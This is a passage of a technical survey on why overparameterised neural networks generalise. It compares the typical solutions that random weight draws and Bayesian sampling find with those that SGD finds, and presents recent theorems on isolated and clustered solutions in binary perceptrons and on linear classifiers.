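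These experiments use very few examples per weight. A network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 200 units has about 157,000 weights, so 1,000 examples amount to five per hidden unit but only 0.006 per weight. The theory still predicts useful learning, because functions that are simple as measured by the kernel occupy most of the weight volume, and the digit labels happen to follow such a function.

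Baglioni and colleagues also tested their assumption by measuring how often random networks produce extreme rescaling factors. It held well for error-function units. With ReLU units and three or five hidden layers, extreme factors were more common than the assumption implies. The predicted learning curves also became less accurate when depth and the number of examples were both large. Beyond about five layers, the sampled networks showed metastability, the long-lived trapping that Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung had found in perceptrons with binary weights.

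### As many examples as weights

In a fully connected network, the number of weights grows with the square of the width. A theory in which the number of examples P grows in proportion to the width N therefore describes networks with far more weights than examples. The regime *near interpolation*, where there are about as many examples as weights, needs a different calculation.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) analyses a network with several hidden layers that learns from a random teacher with the same architecture. The student's prior is the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn, so sampling from its posterior amounts to optimal learning. As the number of examples grows, the student passes through several transitions. With enough data, its hidden units specialise, meaning that they align with the teacher's units instead of reproducing the teacher's average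 behaviour. Specialisation begins in the layers nearest the input and spreads to deeper ones, and within a layer some units specialise before others.

| Theory | How the number of examples P grows | Examples per weight | Effect of the data on hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite width | Stays fixed while N grows | Zero | None that changes predictions |
| Kernel rescaling | In proportion to the width N | Approaches zero | One factor per layer with a single output |
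| Near interpolation | In proportion to N² | Stays finite | Units align with the teacher's |

The specialised state gives the lowest test error, but training algorithms may not reach it. The same calculation also predicts worse solutions, which attract the algorithms. Training in this model can therefore do worse than a typical draw from the Gibbs distribution, whereas in the binary perceptron the algorithms found solutions better than the typical one. A random teacher is an idealisation, so it remains open how often training gets stuck in this way on real tasks.

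### Equilibrium and ordinary training

The finite-width results above all describe equilibrium, where the probability of each weight setting no longer changes with time. The agreement with sampled networks confirms that the theories calculate the Gibbs distribution accurately for those networks, but not that ordinary training reaches it. Langevin dynamics uses the whole training set at each step, a small learning rate, and noise that is equally strong in all directions, unlike the noise in SGD.

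Even Langevin dynamics may be slow. Ringel and colleagues point out that, once the loss is near zero, the weights must diffuse through an enormous region and may meet entropic barriers like those Di Carlo and colleagues described. According to Ringel and colleagues, however, a network's outputs settle about as quickly as its loss. The predictions can then match their equilibrium values while the individual weights are still far from equilibrium, and this is enough for the theories to give the correct test error.

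Training that does not reach equilibrium can be solved at infinite width. Under gradient descent with no noise and no penalty on the weights, each weight moves very little, and the output is nearly a linear function of the changes. The average prediction over random starting points then has the same form as before, but with the neural tangent kernel in place of K. The spread of solutions around this average also differs from the spread under the Gibbs distribution. Training therefore favours certain functions here too, but it does not draw solutions from the Gibbs distribution.

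Ringel and colleagues expect the volume argument to apply to most noisy gradient methods because a search is likely to find the most common functions first. This is plausible when the volumes differ by factors like exp(50), but it is not a derivation, and experiments have to determine whether SGD resembles Bayesian sampling in practice. The specialisation results give a reason for caution, since in that setting training algorithms can fail to reach the most probable state.

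## 2020 to 2024: testing the picture by drawing weights at random

The calculations for wide networks agree with networks sampled from the Gibbs distribution, but they do not settle whether SGD finds typical solutions. A more direct test is to draw weights at random, keep the settings that fit every training example and measure their test error. If these networks generalise as well as gradient-trained ones, the architecture and the data must account for it, because random sampling adds no bias towards particular solutions. Random weights rarely fit the data, so the researchers who ran such tests between 2020 and 2024 mostly used small networks and easy tasks.

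### Linear classifiers on real images

For linear classifiers, a sampler can find solutions without drawing random weights until some happen to fit the examples. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, used LIN-ESS, which moves from solution to solution along random ellipses and calculates in advance which parts of each ellipse fit all the examples. They sampled solutions uniformly on the sphere, as in Gardner's calculation. Their classifiers had 784 weights, one per pixel, and separated handwritten zeros from ones, or shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For each training set size, they drew 10,000 solutions and tested them on 5,000 images.

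With 350 training images, a load of about 0.45, nearly every solution for the digits had a test error below 5%. For the clothing, about 60% of solutions had an error below 5%, and nearly all had one below 8%. A typical spherical student of a random teacher has an error of about 41% at a load of 0.5, so the structure of real images makes typical solutions far better than the classical theory predicts.

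Very bad solutions exist for the same images. Theisen and colleagues built misleading artificial examples from the training images, added them to the training set until it had 783 examples, and trained a classifier on it. The classifier fitted all the genuine training images but got nearly every test image wrong. Drawing weights at random almost never produces a solution this bad.

Theisen and colleagues then increased the number of weights while keeping the load fixed. They used synthetic data in up to 1,000 dimensions, and networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. In both cases the test errors concentrated around a single value, which depended on the load and the difficulty of the task. They conjectured that this happens for any such class of models at every load between 0 and 1, given some regularity conditions.

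They proved it for a simplified model in which all pairs of examples have the same correlation ρ, after one multiplies each input by its label. The score of an example is then the sum of a part that all examples share and a part of its own. A solution that fits many examples probably has a large shared part, so it will probably classify the next example correctly too. The typical error is about

(1 − ρ) / (Pρ)

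or 1% for ρ = 0.5 and 100 examples. The concentration in this model is weak, because the spread of the errors shrinks no faster than their average. In the same example, about 37% of the solutions have an error above 1%. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, later proved the conjecture for two linear models at low loads, but noted that the original analysis relies on a condition that holds only when the signal is strong.

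Theisen and colleagues expected their conclusions to hold under other measures, because any reasonable distribution on the sphere gives zero probability to sets of zero volume. But the unusually good and unusually bad solutions have a tiny, nonzero volume, so a training method that strongly favours them can still make them typical.

### How often SGD returns the same function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two distributions for deep networks by the functions they produce. They defined a function as the list of answers a network gives on 100 test images. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 training images, or about 0.005 images per weight.

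They trained the network a million times from different random starting points, stopping each time at zero training error, and counted how often each function appeared. For the Bayesian side, they drew a million sets of outputs instead of weights, using the infinite-width formula, in which the kernel replaces the weights, and took the sign of each output as the answer.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the probabilities that the two methods gave such a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

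This agreement is striking because there are about 10^30 possible lists of 100 answers. More than half of them contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about 167,000 contain three or fewer. Yet both methods mostly produce lists with very few errors. Mingard and colleagues measured this preference by flipping chosen numbers of answers and estimating the Bayesian probability of each resulting list. The probability fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors.

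They found similar agreement for convolutional networks on clothing images, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for several variants of SGD. They concluded that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like a Bayesian sampler, and that the choice of training method has a smaller effect. This effect is not negligible. With one variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

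The agreement broke down when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks then had an average test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian draws. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. In this case, training found atypical solutions that generalised worse than the typical ones.

Like Ringel and colleagues, Mingard and colleagues argue heuristically that training tends to reach the functions with the largest volumes first. Noisy labels reduce the differences in volume, so the details of the algorithm matter more. Mingard and colleagues compare training to evolution, which tends to find the RNA shapes that the most genetic sequences produce. The argument doesn't need training to reach equilibrium, but it gives no estimate of how large the differences in volume must be.

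### Guess and check

Drawing the weights at random avoids the infinite-width approximation. In 2022, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, with a method they called guess and check. It draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. They used a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and tested it on separating two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images using between 2 and 32 training examples.

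Chiang and colleagues found that these networks reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They called their explanation the volume hypothesis because it attributes good generalisation to the large volume of good solutions rather than to a preference of SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) had earlier supported a similar idea by comparing 13 methods of training an image classifier, 11 that use gradients and two that don't. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, which suggested that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of training method.

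In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights of a layer by 10 multiplies the output by 10. If the network already classifies every example correctly, this pushes the loss towards zero without changing any of its answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer to a standard size before calculating the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss and, within each bin, compared those trained by SGD with those drawn at random.

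In the slides for a talk on the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang notes that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most randomly drawn solutions have a higher loss. If SGD regularly reaches a low-loss region that random draws seldom hit, the networks in that region are rare among all interpolating solutions. Equal accuracy within a bin would show that networks with the same loss generalise alike, but it would not show that a typical interpolating solution generalises as well as a trained one.

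### Repeating the draw with better training

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in how the SGD networks were initialised. Starting weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large, so the network's outputs are large too. Once every training example is classified correctly, the loss and its gradient are almost zero, and SGD practically stops. Kaiming initialisation, the standard practice, keeps the outputs moderate by scaling the starting weights to the size of each layer.

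The table gives their average test errors for LeNets that learned to separate zeros from sevens using 16 MNIST images, eight of each. All the networks fitted the training images perfectly.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Random draws | 17.2% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 16.4% |
| SGD from Kaiming initialisation | 3.7% |
| SGD from randomly drawn solutions (Kaiming scale) | about 5% |

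Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network does not change its answers, so it does not affect random draws. The similarity that Chiang and colleagues reported therefore came largely from poorly trained SGD networks. The last row gives the most direct evidence about volume. In those runs, SGD started from solutions that already fitted the data, with an average error of 17.5%, and moved nearly all of them to better ones.

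Peleg and Hein also objected to the normalised loss, because dividing by the sizes of the layers overestimates how sharply a network can respond to its input, and the overestimate can grow with layer width. They divided instead by the steepest response to any training or test image, which makes the result a rough measure of the distance between an image and the decision boundary. Randomly drawn networks in a given loss bin improved with width under the older normalisation but got worse under the new one. Because the choice of normalisation can reverse the conclusion, they based their main claims on the average test accuracy of all the networks that fit the data.

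By that measure, width helped only SGD. They widened LeNet from 269 to 43,746 weights for MNIST, and also widened a fully connected network and a small residual network. SGD's accuracy rose with width in every case. The accuracy of random draws hardly changed, except for a small early gain on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random network fitted the data also hardly changed.

Random draws got worse as layers were added, and SGD got worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful. The effects of width and depth also do not carry over to every model. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth when a network learns a matrix as a product of several others.

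### Why the method stops at tiny data sets

If a random binary classifier gets each example right with probability 1/2, it fits P examples with probability 2^(−P). Fitting 32 examples takes about 4.3 billion draws on average, and collecting 100 such networks takes about 430 billion. With 64 examples, a computer that tested a billion networks a second would need almost 600 years to find one. With ten classes instead of two, 32 examples would take about 10^32 draws. Peleg and Hein therefore use at most 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10 in their main experiments, which is fewer than one image per thousand weights in the full-sized LeNet.

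The chance that a network fitting the current examples also fits one more is, on average, the test accuracy of a typical solution. In the experiment with 16 images, that accuracy was 82.8%, so a seventeenth image would make the search about 1.2 times as long. If the networks did no better than coin flips, it would double the search. The length of the search is therefore a measure of how well typical solutions generalise.

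This explains how Peleg and Hein could also run the test on zeros and sevens with 128 images, where guessing labels by coin flip would need about 3 × 10^38 draws. If typical solutions were 90% accurate after the first 16 images, fitting the other 112 would lengthen the search by a factor of only about 130,000. At 128 images, greater width still helped SGD but not the random draws. On harder tasks, typical solutions are less accurate, so the search becomes impractically long with far fewer images.

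For larger data sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues switched to gradient-free searches, such as one that changes a single weight at a time. The solutions these found also generalised about as well as those from SGD, but Chiang acknowledges in slides that this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves its weights step by step does not draw uniformly from the solutions. In the binary perceptron, for example, simple gradient-free rules end in rare, dense clusters of solutions.

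### Architecture or training

Chiang and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues infer that the architecture explains most of the generalisation and that the bias of SGD is secondary. Peleg and Hein infer that SGD has a strong bias of its own, at least as networks become wider. The results for zeros and sevens are compatible with both views. Guessing gives an error of 50%, a typical solution for 16 images gives 17.2%, and a trained network gives 3.7%. Drawing solutions at random therefore removes about two thirds of the error, and SGD removes most of the rest.

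The dispute is partly about which of these gains needs explaining. Mingard and colleagues separate why networks with more weights than examples generalise at all from how tuning makes them generalise better, and they argue that SGD mainly matters for the second. On that reading, an improvement from 17.2% to 3.7% is a refinement. However, the volume hypothesis is a claim about which solutions fill most of the space, and in this task solutions as good as the trained ones clearly do not.

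The experiments also used different amounts of data. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images and found typical solutions slightly better than those of SGD, whereas Peleg and Hein mostly used 32 or fewer. Typical solutions may catch up with more examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that SGD's lead generally shrinks between 30 and 600 examples. But the studies also used different networks and sampling methods, and Peleg and Hein point out that the infinite-width approximation behind the Bayesian draws does not apply to practical networks.

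### Why good solutions would fill more volume

Even where typical solutions generalise, saying that good solutions fill more volume nearly restates that fact. Pakman and colleagues call volume, as a basic explanation, "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a solution is good depends on the correct answers to new examples, which neither the weights nor the training set determines. If one kept the training images and their labels but reversed the correct labels of all other images, the volumes would stay the same but the good solutions would become bad.

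An explanation therefore needs a property of the architecture that does not refer to the test set. The leading candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, as in the kernel calculations. Mingard and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of test images for which a small alteration changes the network's answer. Functions with a low share, which are simple in this sense, had higher Bayesian probabilities and fewer errors on MNIST.

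Pakman and colleagues describe how Yakir Berchenko, and separately Buzaglo and colleagues, derived a generalisation guarantee from simplicity bias in 2024. If random weights compute the correct function with probability p, guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so it effectively chooses from about 1/p functions. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, not with the number of weights.

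The shell argument of Haussler and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. The interpolating solutions have a total probability of at least p, because they include all the weights that compute the correct function. The expected share of them with a test error above ε is therefore at most

(1 − ε)^P / p

For p = 2^(−40) and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2% at 300 examples, however many weights the network has. At 200 examples it exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee.

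The probability p is larger when many of the weights don't affect the output. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output, each of its 5,050 weights can be −1, 0 or 1, and five hidden units are enough to compute the correct function. Those five units use 505 weights. If the output weights of the other 45 units are zero, their 4,500 incoming weights can take any values. Only 550 weights have to be right, so p is at least 3^(−550), compared with 3^(−5050) if every weight mattered. The bound then requires about one-ninth as many examples.

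When weights are continuous, the weight settings that copy a smaller network by making some output weights exactly zero have no volume. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) instead count the settings close to such a copy, and prove that typical ReLU networks generalise when a smaller network explains the data.

Like the kernel argument, these guarantees assume that the correct rule is simple for the architecture. They also apply only to networks drawn at random, so they cannot explain why SGD improved with width in the LeNet experiments.

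## 2021 to 2026: proofs about which solutions algorithms can find

Guess-and-check experiments can compare typical and trained solutions only on tiny data sets, but for the binary perceptron with random labels, mathematicians can prove statements about every large network. Building on Krauth and Mézard's 1989 analysis, Huang and Kabashima predicted that almost all solutions are isolated. In 2015 Baldassi and colleagues conjectured that successful algorithms find rare dense clusters instead. By November 2026 mathematicians had proved that typical solutions are isolated at every load, that the rare dense clusters exist at small loads, and that two broad classes of algorithms cannot find isolated solutions. All of these results count solutions uniformly and let the number of weights N grow at a fixed load.

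### Isolation at every load

The proofs start from the planted model, an easier problem that draws a solution first and then draws examples it fits. This is the teacher-student model, with the solution as teacher. To prove that the teacher is isolated, it is enough to show that the average number of other solutions nearby is tiny. For binary weights at a load of 1, the inner edge of the ring of wrong students lies at an error of 0.085, so almost certainly no other solution differs from the teacher in fewer than about 1.8% of the weights. Since the teacher is statistically identical to a uniform draw from the solutions, almost all solutions are isolated when a teacher supplies the labels.

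Proofs are harder for random labels. The planted model produces each data set with a probability proportional to its number of solutions, so data sets with many solutions appear more often than they do under random labelling. A result proved for the planted model carries over to random labels only if nearly every randomly labelled data set has close to the average number of solutions.

Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved that typical solutions are isolated in the symmetric perceptron, in which every score must lie between −κ and κ. At every load below capacity (about 1.82 for κ = 1), the typical number of solutions differs from the average by at most a factor that is a power of N. The chance that a planted solution has a close neighbour shrinks faster than any power of 1/N, so typical solutions are isolated too. The proof assumed that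 a certain function has only one critical point, and plots supported this assumption. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, removed the assumption. They also showed that the number of solutions divided by its average converges to a lognormal distribution.

The standard perceptron does not allow this comparison, because the typical number of solutions is exponentially smaller than the average. Gong and Li found a way around it in October 2026. The fraction of solutions with a close neighbour is a sum over pairs of nearby settings, in which each pair that fits the data contributes 1/Z, where Z is the number of solutions. The difficulty is that Z varies so much between data sets. Gong and Li let the number of examples vary too, according to a Poisson distribution, so that the examples that rule out a setting w occur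 independently of the examples that w fits. If w is a solution, any further example that w fits can only remove other solutions. Extra examples therefore make a neighbour less likely to survive and make 1/Z larger. Because the two effects run in opposite directions, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. Summing over all pairs then eliminates Z and leaves a bound on the average fraction of solutions with a neighbour within a given distance:

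3√P · Σ exp(−P Δ(k)/2)

The sum runs over all settings within that distance of w, k is the number of weights in which a setting differs from w, and Δ(k) is the chance that a random example fits one of the two but not the other. This chance is of order √(k/N), so each term is at most exp(−c√(Nk)) for some positive constant c. When k/N is small, the product of this bound and the number of settings that differ from w in k weights is still small.

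With normally distributed inputs, a margin of zero, a load of 0.4 and a million weights, the average fraction of solutions that have another solution one weight flip away is at most about exp(−106). With 1,000 weights, the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. For very large networks at this load, the bound implies that a typical solution has no other solution differing in up to about 0.017% of the weights, though the true distance to the nearest solution may be larger.

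The theorem covers every positive load, every margin and any inputs whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. At most a fraction exp(−c√N) of solutions have a neighbour. Gong and Li argue that this is the right order, because a solution classifies about √N of the examples only just correctly, and flipping one weight misclassifies each of these with a fixed probability. Solutions with exponentially many others nearby are rarer still, at most a fraction exp(−cN), in line with the 2015 prediction.

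### A rare cluster that spans weight space

In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved that connected solutions also exist. They treated two solutions as connected if they differ in a single weight, and called each connected group a cluster. In the symmetric perceptron at a small enough load, some cluster almost certainly contains two solutions that differ in every weight. For any chosen ε, if the load is small enough, some cluster in the standard perceptron contains two solutions that differ in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the weights. They call such a cluster a wide web.

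They also gave an algorithm that takes about N² steps to find solutions in it, adapting a voting method that Jeong Han Kim and James Roche published in 1998. The algorithm first sets most of the weights arbitrarily. It then sets the next block by a vote among the examples, giving each weight the sign that raises the most scores. It sets later, smaller blocks the same way, but counts only the votes of examples whose scores still need raising. For the standard perceptron at a margin of zero, with a million weights and 100 examples, the first vote sets about 125,000 weights. This raises every score by about 10, whereas a random score has a standard deviation of 1.

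The arbitrary weights connect the solutions. Changing one of them and repeating the votes gives another solution, and Abbe and colleagues used further runs of the algorithm to build a chain of intermediate solutions between the two. Since most weights are arbitrary, changing them one after another leads across almost all of weight space.

The wide web requires a small load, but in the symmetric model smaller clusters exist at every load below capacity. Abbe and colleagues proved this by showing that almost all solutions with a margin above the required one lie in clusters whose diameter is a fixed fraction of N. For the standard model, they reached the same conclusion by also assuming that the capacity varies continuously with the margin.

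Together with the isolation theorem, these results prove that the two kinds of solution coexist. Clusters with more than one member together contain at most a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions. Nobody has proved at what load the wide web disappears. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, calculated without the replica method that the local entropy breaks down between loads of 0.77 and 0.78, close to the 2015 estimate. Stojnic (2025), in *Binary perceptron computational gap*, estimated the limit for efficient algorithms at about 0.7764, but neither calculation is a theorem about algorithms.

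### Stable algorithms

The existence of a wide web does not stop an algorithm from finding an isolated solution. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, studied algorithms whose output changes little when the data change slightly. Let G be the table of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and mix in a little fresh noise G′:

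G̃ = √(1 − η) G + √η G′

Here η shrinks to zero as N grows, though more slowly than (ln N)/N. An algorithm is stable if, with probability approaching 1, its outputs for G and G̃ differ in only a vanishing share of the weights. Kim and Roche's voting method is stable, and so is any algorithm whose output is a polynomial in the data of degree well below N/ln N.

At every load and margin, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. To see why, suppose an algorithm has found an isolated solution for G and finds one for G̃ with probability S. Both outputs lie in the same small region because the algorithm is stable. The region therefore contains exactly one solution for G̃ with probability at least S, since a second would be too close to the first for it to be isolated.

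An isolated solution has at least one example that it only just classifies correctly, because otherwise one could flip a weight without causing an error. The added noise is large enough to push that example either way, so any setting in the region fits G̃ with probability at most about one half. The region can then be divided into two parts so that the probabilities of each containing a solution have a product of at least 2S²/9. Settings that are close together tend to fit or fail together, so the probability that both parts contain a solution is at least this product. If both do, the region holds two solutions, which happens with probability at most 1 − S. So 2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S, which gives the limit of 0.842.

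This does not rule out an algorithm that finds isolated solutions 80% of the time. A second theorem shows that if a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability close to 1, that solution is isolated with probability close to 0. Kim and Roche's method therefore almost always returns an atypical solution at the loads where it succeeds. Gong and colleagues expect that lowering the bound of 0.842 to zero will need new ideas. Li and Schoenbach point out that repeated runs would not clearly help an unreliable algorithm, because nobody knows an efficient way to check that a solution is isolated.

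### The overlap gap property

Earlier proofs that stable algorithms fail relied on the overlap gap property. According to *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), a problem has this property if any two near-optimal solutions are either within a distance ν₁ of each other or at least a larger distance ν₂ apart. Suppose the data change gradually into an unrelated data set, and the same gap holds between solutions to any two data sets along the way. A stable algorithm's output moves in small steps, so it cannot cross the gap. If solutions to unrelated data sets are always far apart, the algorithm must fail on at least one of the data sets along the way. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) contrasts this provable barrier with the clustering of solutions, which had been only a hypothetical explanation of why problems are hard.

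A problem can have the overlap-gap property and still be easy. Random systems of linear equations modulo two have it, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) gave a non-algebraic example by proving that finding the shortest path through a random graph has the property too. Low-degree polynomials, which are stable, can solve that problem in sparse random graphs. An overlap gap is therefore a reason to suspect that a problem is hard, but proving that a particular class of algorithms fails takes a further argument.

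The argument compares solutions to two related data sets. Isolated solutions to the same data set are far apart by definition, but this does not directly determine how far they are from solutions to the other. Gong and colleagues could not control those distances, so they used the correlation between neighbouring settings instead.

### Algorithms that fix one weight at a time

The data table has one row per example and one column per weight. An online algorithm here receives the columns one at a time and must permanently set each weight before receiving the next column. Its memory and computing time are unlimited. SBPI is not online in this sense, because it takes one example at a time and keeps revising its weights.

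In November 2026 Li and Schoenbach proved that the probability that an online algorithm finds an isolated solution tends to zero at every load and margin. The result also holds for the symmetric perceptron. The proof requires only that no other solution lie within a distance that grows faster than (ln N)⁴, which is a much weaker condition than isolation by a fixed fraction of the weights.

Suppose that a solution is isolated if no other solution lies within 100 sign flips of it, and that the algorithm has 50 weights left to set. There are about 10^15 ways to set them, but at most one can give an isolated solution, because any two differ in at most 50 weights. To find that solution, the algorithm must choose all 50 signs correctly.

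The remaining columns are statistically interchangeable, so a column that the algorithm would sign wrongly if it came next is as likely to come next as any other. Li and Schoenbach used this to show that, for a suitable r, a successful algorithm almost always gives each of the last r columns the sign it would have given if that column had come first among them. The algorithm therefore chooses the last r signs by one fixed rule, which is settled before it sees any of those columns.

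Such a rule rarely produces a unique completion. If the completion is unique, flipping any one of its signs must push some example's score below its margin, so at least one score must lie in a narrow band above its margin, with width of order √(ln P / r). The last r columns contribute a sum of r independent terms to each score, and these sums are approximately normal, so the chance that every score meets its margin while at least one lies in the band tends to zero when r grows faster than (ln N)⁴.

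### How far provable algorithms reach

Online algorithms also have an exact limit for finding any solution at all. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, calculated it by treating each score as a random walk that the algorithm can push. The choice of sign for a new column pushes all P scores at once, but the total push is limited, so with more examples each receives less. For a load α, the mean squared push per example can be at most 2/(πα). If E is the smallest value that guarantees a final score above the margin, the threshold is

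α = 2/(πE)

At a margin of zero, computer-assisted bounds place E between 1.736 and 1.944, which puts the threshold between 0.327 and 0.367. For loads below the threshold, Jo and Lee give an algorithm that needs only about NP arithmetic operations. No online algorithm succeeds with probability approaching 1 above the threshold, however long it computes. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) gave the best earlier guarantee for any efficient algorithm, a load of 0.1.

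| Load at margin 0, random labels | What happens there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's voting method succeeds below this load | Proof |
| 0.1 | The discrepancy algorithm succeeds up to this load | Proof |
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm succeeds below this load | Proof |
| 0.367 | Every online algorithm fails above this load | Proof |
| 0.75–0.77 | The best practical algorithms stop succeeding | Simulation |
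| 0.77–0.78 | The local entropy of dense clusters breaks down | Calculation |
| 0.833 | The last solutions disappear | Proof |

The gap between the online threshold and the capacity, here 0.367 and 0.833, depends on the margin κ. The two agree to leading order when κ is large and positive, but the capacity is greater by a factor of order κ² when κ is large and negative.

Practical message-passing methods work far above the online threshold because they revise every weight many times, so the online theorem does not cover them. The theorem for stable algorithms applies to them only if they are proved stable. At loads between 0.367 and about 0.75, the evidence that these methods end in dense clusters still comes mainly from simulations.

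### Random labels and a single layer

The theorems identify the kind of solution that these algorithms find, but not how well it generalises, because every solution for random labels has a test error of one half. The evidence that solutions in dense clusters have lower test error still comes from the replica calculations and simulations that began in 2015.

The theorems for stable and online algorithms cannot carry over unchanged to a teacher's labels, because their proofs treat each input multiplied by its label as pure noise, and a teacher's labels bias these products towards the teacher. Above a load of 1.5, Max-Sum finds the teacher even though it is then the only solution and so completely isolated. Labels that follow a rule can therefore guide an algorithm to an isolated solution.

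The theorems also do not cover continuous weights. Gong and colleagues leave the spherical perceptron as an open problem. There, the equivalent of an isolated solution would be a small cluster far from all other solutions. The question arises only for negative margins, because at margins of zero or more the solutions on the sphere form a single connected region.

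## 2024 to 2026: theorems on the test error of typical solutions

Other theorems from 2024 to 2026 describe how well typical solutions predict when the labels follow a rule. For linear classifiers trained on few examples, nearly all interpolating solutions have the same test error, which can be close to that of guessing. For some deep networks, nearly all interpolating solutions predict well if a much smaller network could have produced the labels.

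### Linear classifiers at low load

Chen and El Alaoui studied the weight vectors of fixed length in N dimensions that classify P examples correctly with margin κ, counting each vector equally, as Gardner did. Their examples come from one of two models. In the Gaussian mixture model, the inputs form two overlapping clouds, one for each label, with centres on opposite sides of the origin along a fixed direction. In the logistic model, the inputs are standard normal, and the label is more likely to be +1 the further an input lies along a fixed direction.

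In both models, the signal strength λ controls how much the inputs reveal about the labels, and it stays fixed as N grows. In the mixture, each centre lies √λ standard deviations from the origin. A classifier whose overlap with the true direction is x has a test error equal to the chance that a standard normal number falls below −√λ x. At λ = 1, a classifier that uses the true direction (x = 1) has a test error of 16%.

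Their main result is a large-deviation principle, a formula for how fast the share of unusual solutions shrinks as N grows. At small enough loads, the share of interpolating solutions with overlap close to x is about

exp( N [s(x) − s_max] )

where s_max is the highest value of s, and s(x) is the minimum over q of

α⟨ln H(u)⟩ + q / (2(1 − q)) + ½ ln((1 − x²)(1 − q))

with u = (κ − xS − √((1 − x²)q) Z) / √((1 − x²)(1 − q))

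As before, H(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u, and the brackets denote an average over S and Z. Z is standard normal, and S is the score that the true direction gives a training example. In the mixture, S is normal with mean √λ and variance 1. At x = 0 the formula becomes Gardner's entropy.

At low loads, s(x) has a single peak. For the mixture, its position solves two equations:

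x / √(1 − x²) = α √(λ(1 − q)) ⟨g(u)/H(u)⟩

q / (1 − q) = α ⟨(g(u)/H(u))²⟩

where g is the standard normal density. The ratio g(u)/H(u) is the mean of a standard normal number given that it exceeds u, so it measures how far each example pushes the solutions towards itself. The first equation adds up the parts of these pushes that point along the true direction. The second is Gardner's equation for the overlap q between two solutions, except that q now leaves out the parts of both solutions along the true direction. All but an exponentially small fraction of solutions have an overlap close to this x, and therefore nearly the same test error.

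The proof adds training examples one at a time. The main difficulty is that a new example might eliminate almost all the remaining solutions. Chen and El Alaoui ruled this out by showing that a large set of solutions contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and a single example is very unlikely to eliminate them all. Their argument also proves Gardner's formula for negative margins at small loads, where earlier proofs did not apply.

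### A worked case

For the Gaussian mixture at a load of 0.1, with λ = 1 and κ = 0, the equations give x ≈ 0.073 and q ≈ 0.057, so a typical interpolating solution has a test error of about 47%.

A Bayesian weighting, which does not require a perfect fit, improves this only slightly. Chen and El Alaoui show that a draw from the posterior has an overlap of αλ/(1 + αλ), which is 0.091 here and gives an error of 46%. But the average of these draws, rescaled to full length, has an overlap of √0.091 ≈ 0.30 and an error of 38%, the lowest that any classifier can reach from these data.

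Averaging the interpolating solutions helps almost as much, and the average is itself a solution, as it was for the spherical perceptron. Two typical solutions have an overlap of about 0.062, so the average of all the solutions is √0.062 ≈ 0.25 times as long as a single solution. Its overlap with the true direction is therefore 0.073/0.25, or just under 0.30, and its error is also about 38%. According to the large-deviation formula, only a fraction of about exp(−0.03N) of solutions, or exp(−90) at N = 3,000, have an overlap of at least 0.30 with the true direction.

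Typical solutions do so badly because the examples constrain only a tenth of the directions in weight space. On average, 90% of a solution's squared length lies in the other directions, where its components are random. These random components add noise to its predictions, and averaging over many solutions cancels them.

### Trained solutions against typical ones

Chen and El Alaoui compared the typical solution with the results of two algorithms, using N = 3,000, λ = 1, κ = 0 and 20 random data sets at each load from 0.01 to 1. The first algorithm was gradient descent on the logistic loss, a smooth penalty that shrinks as an example's score rises. With no margin requirement, gradient descent does not change the weights in directions orthogonal to every example, as in linear regression.

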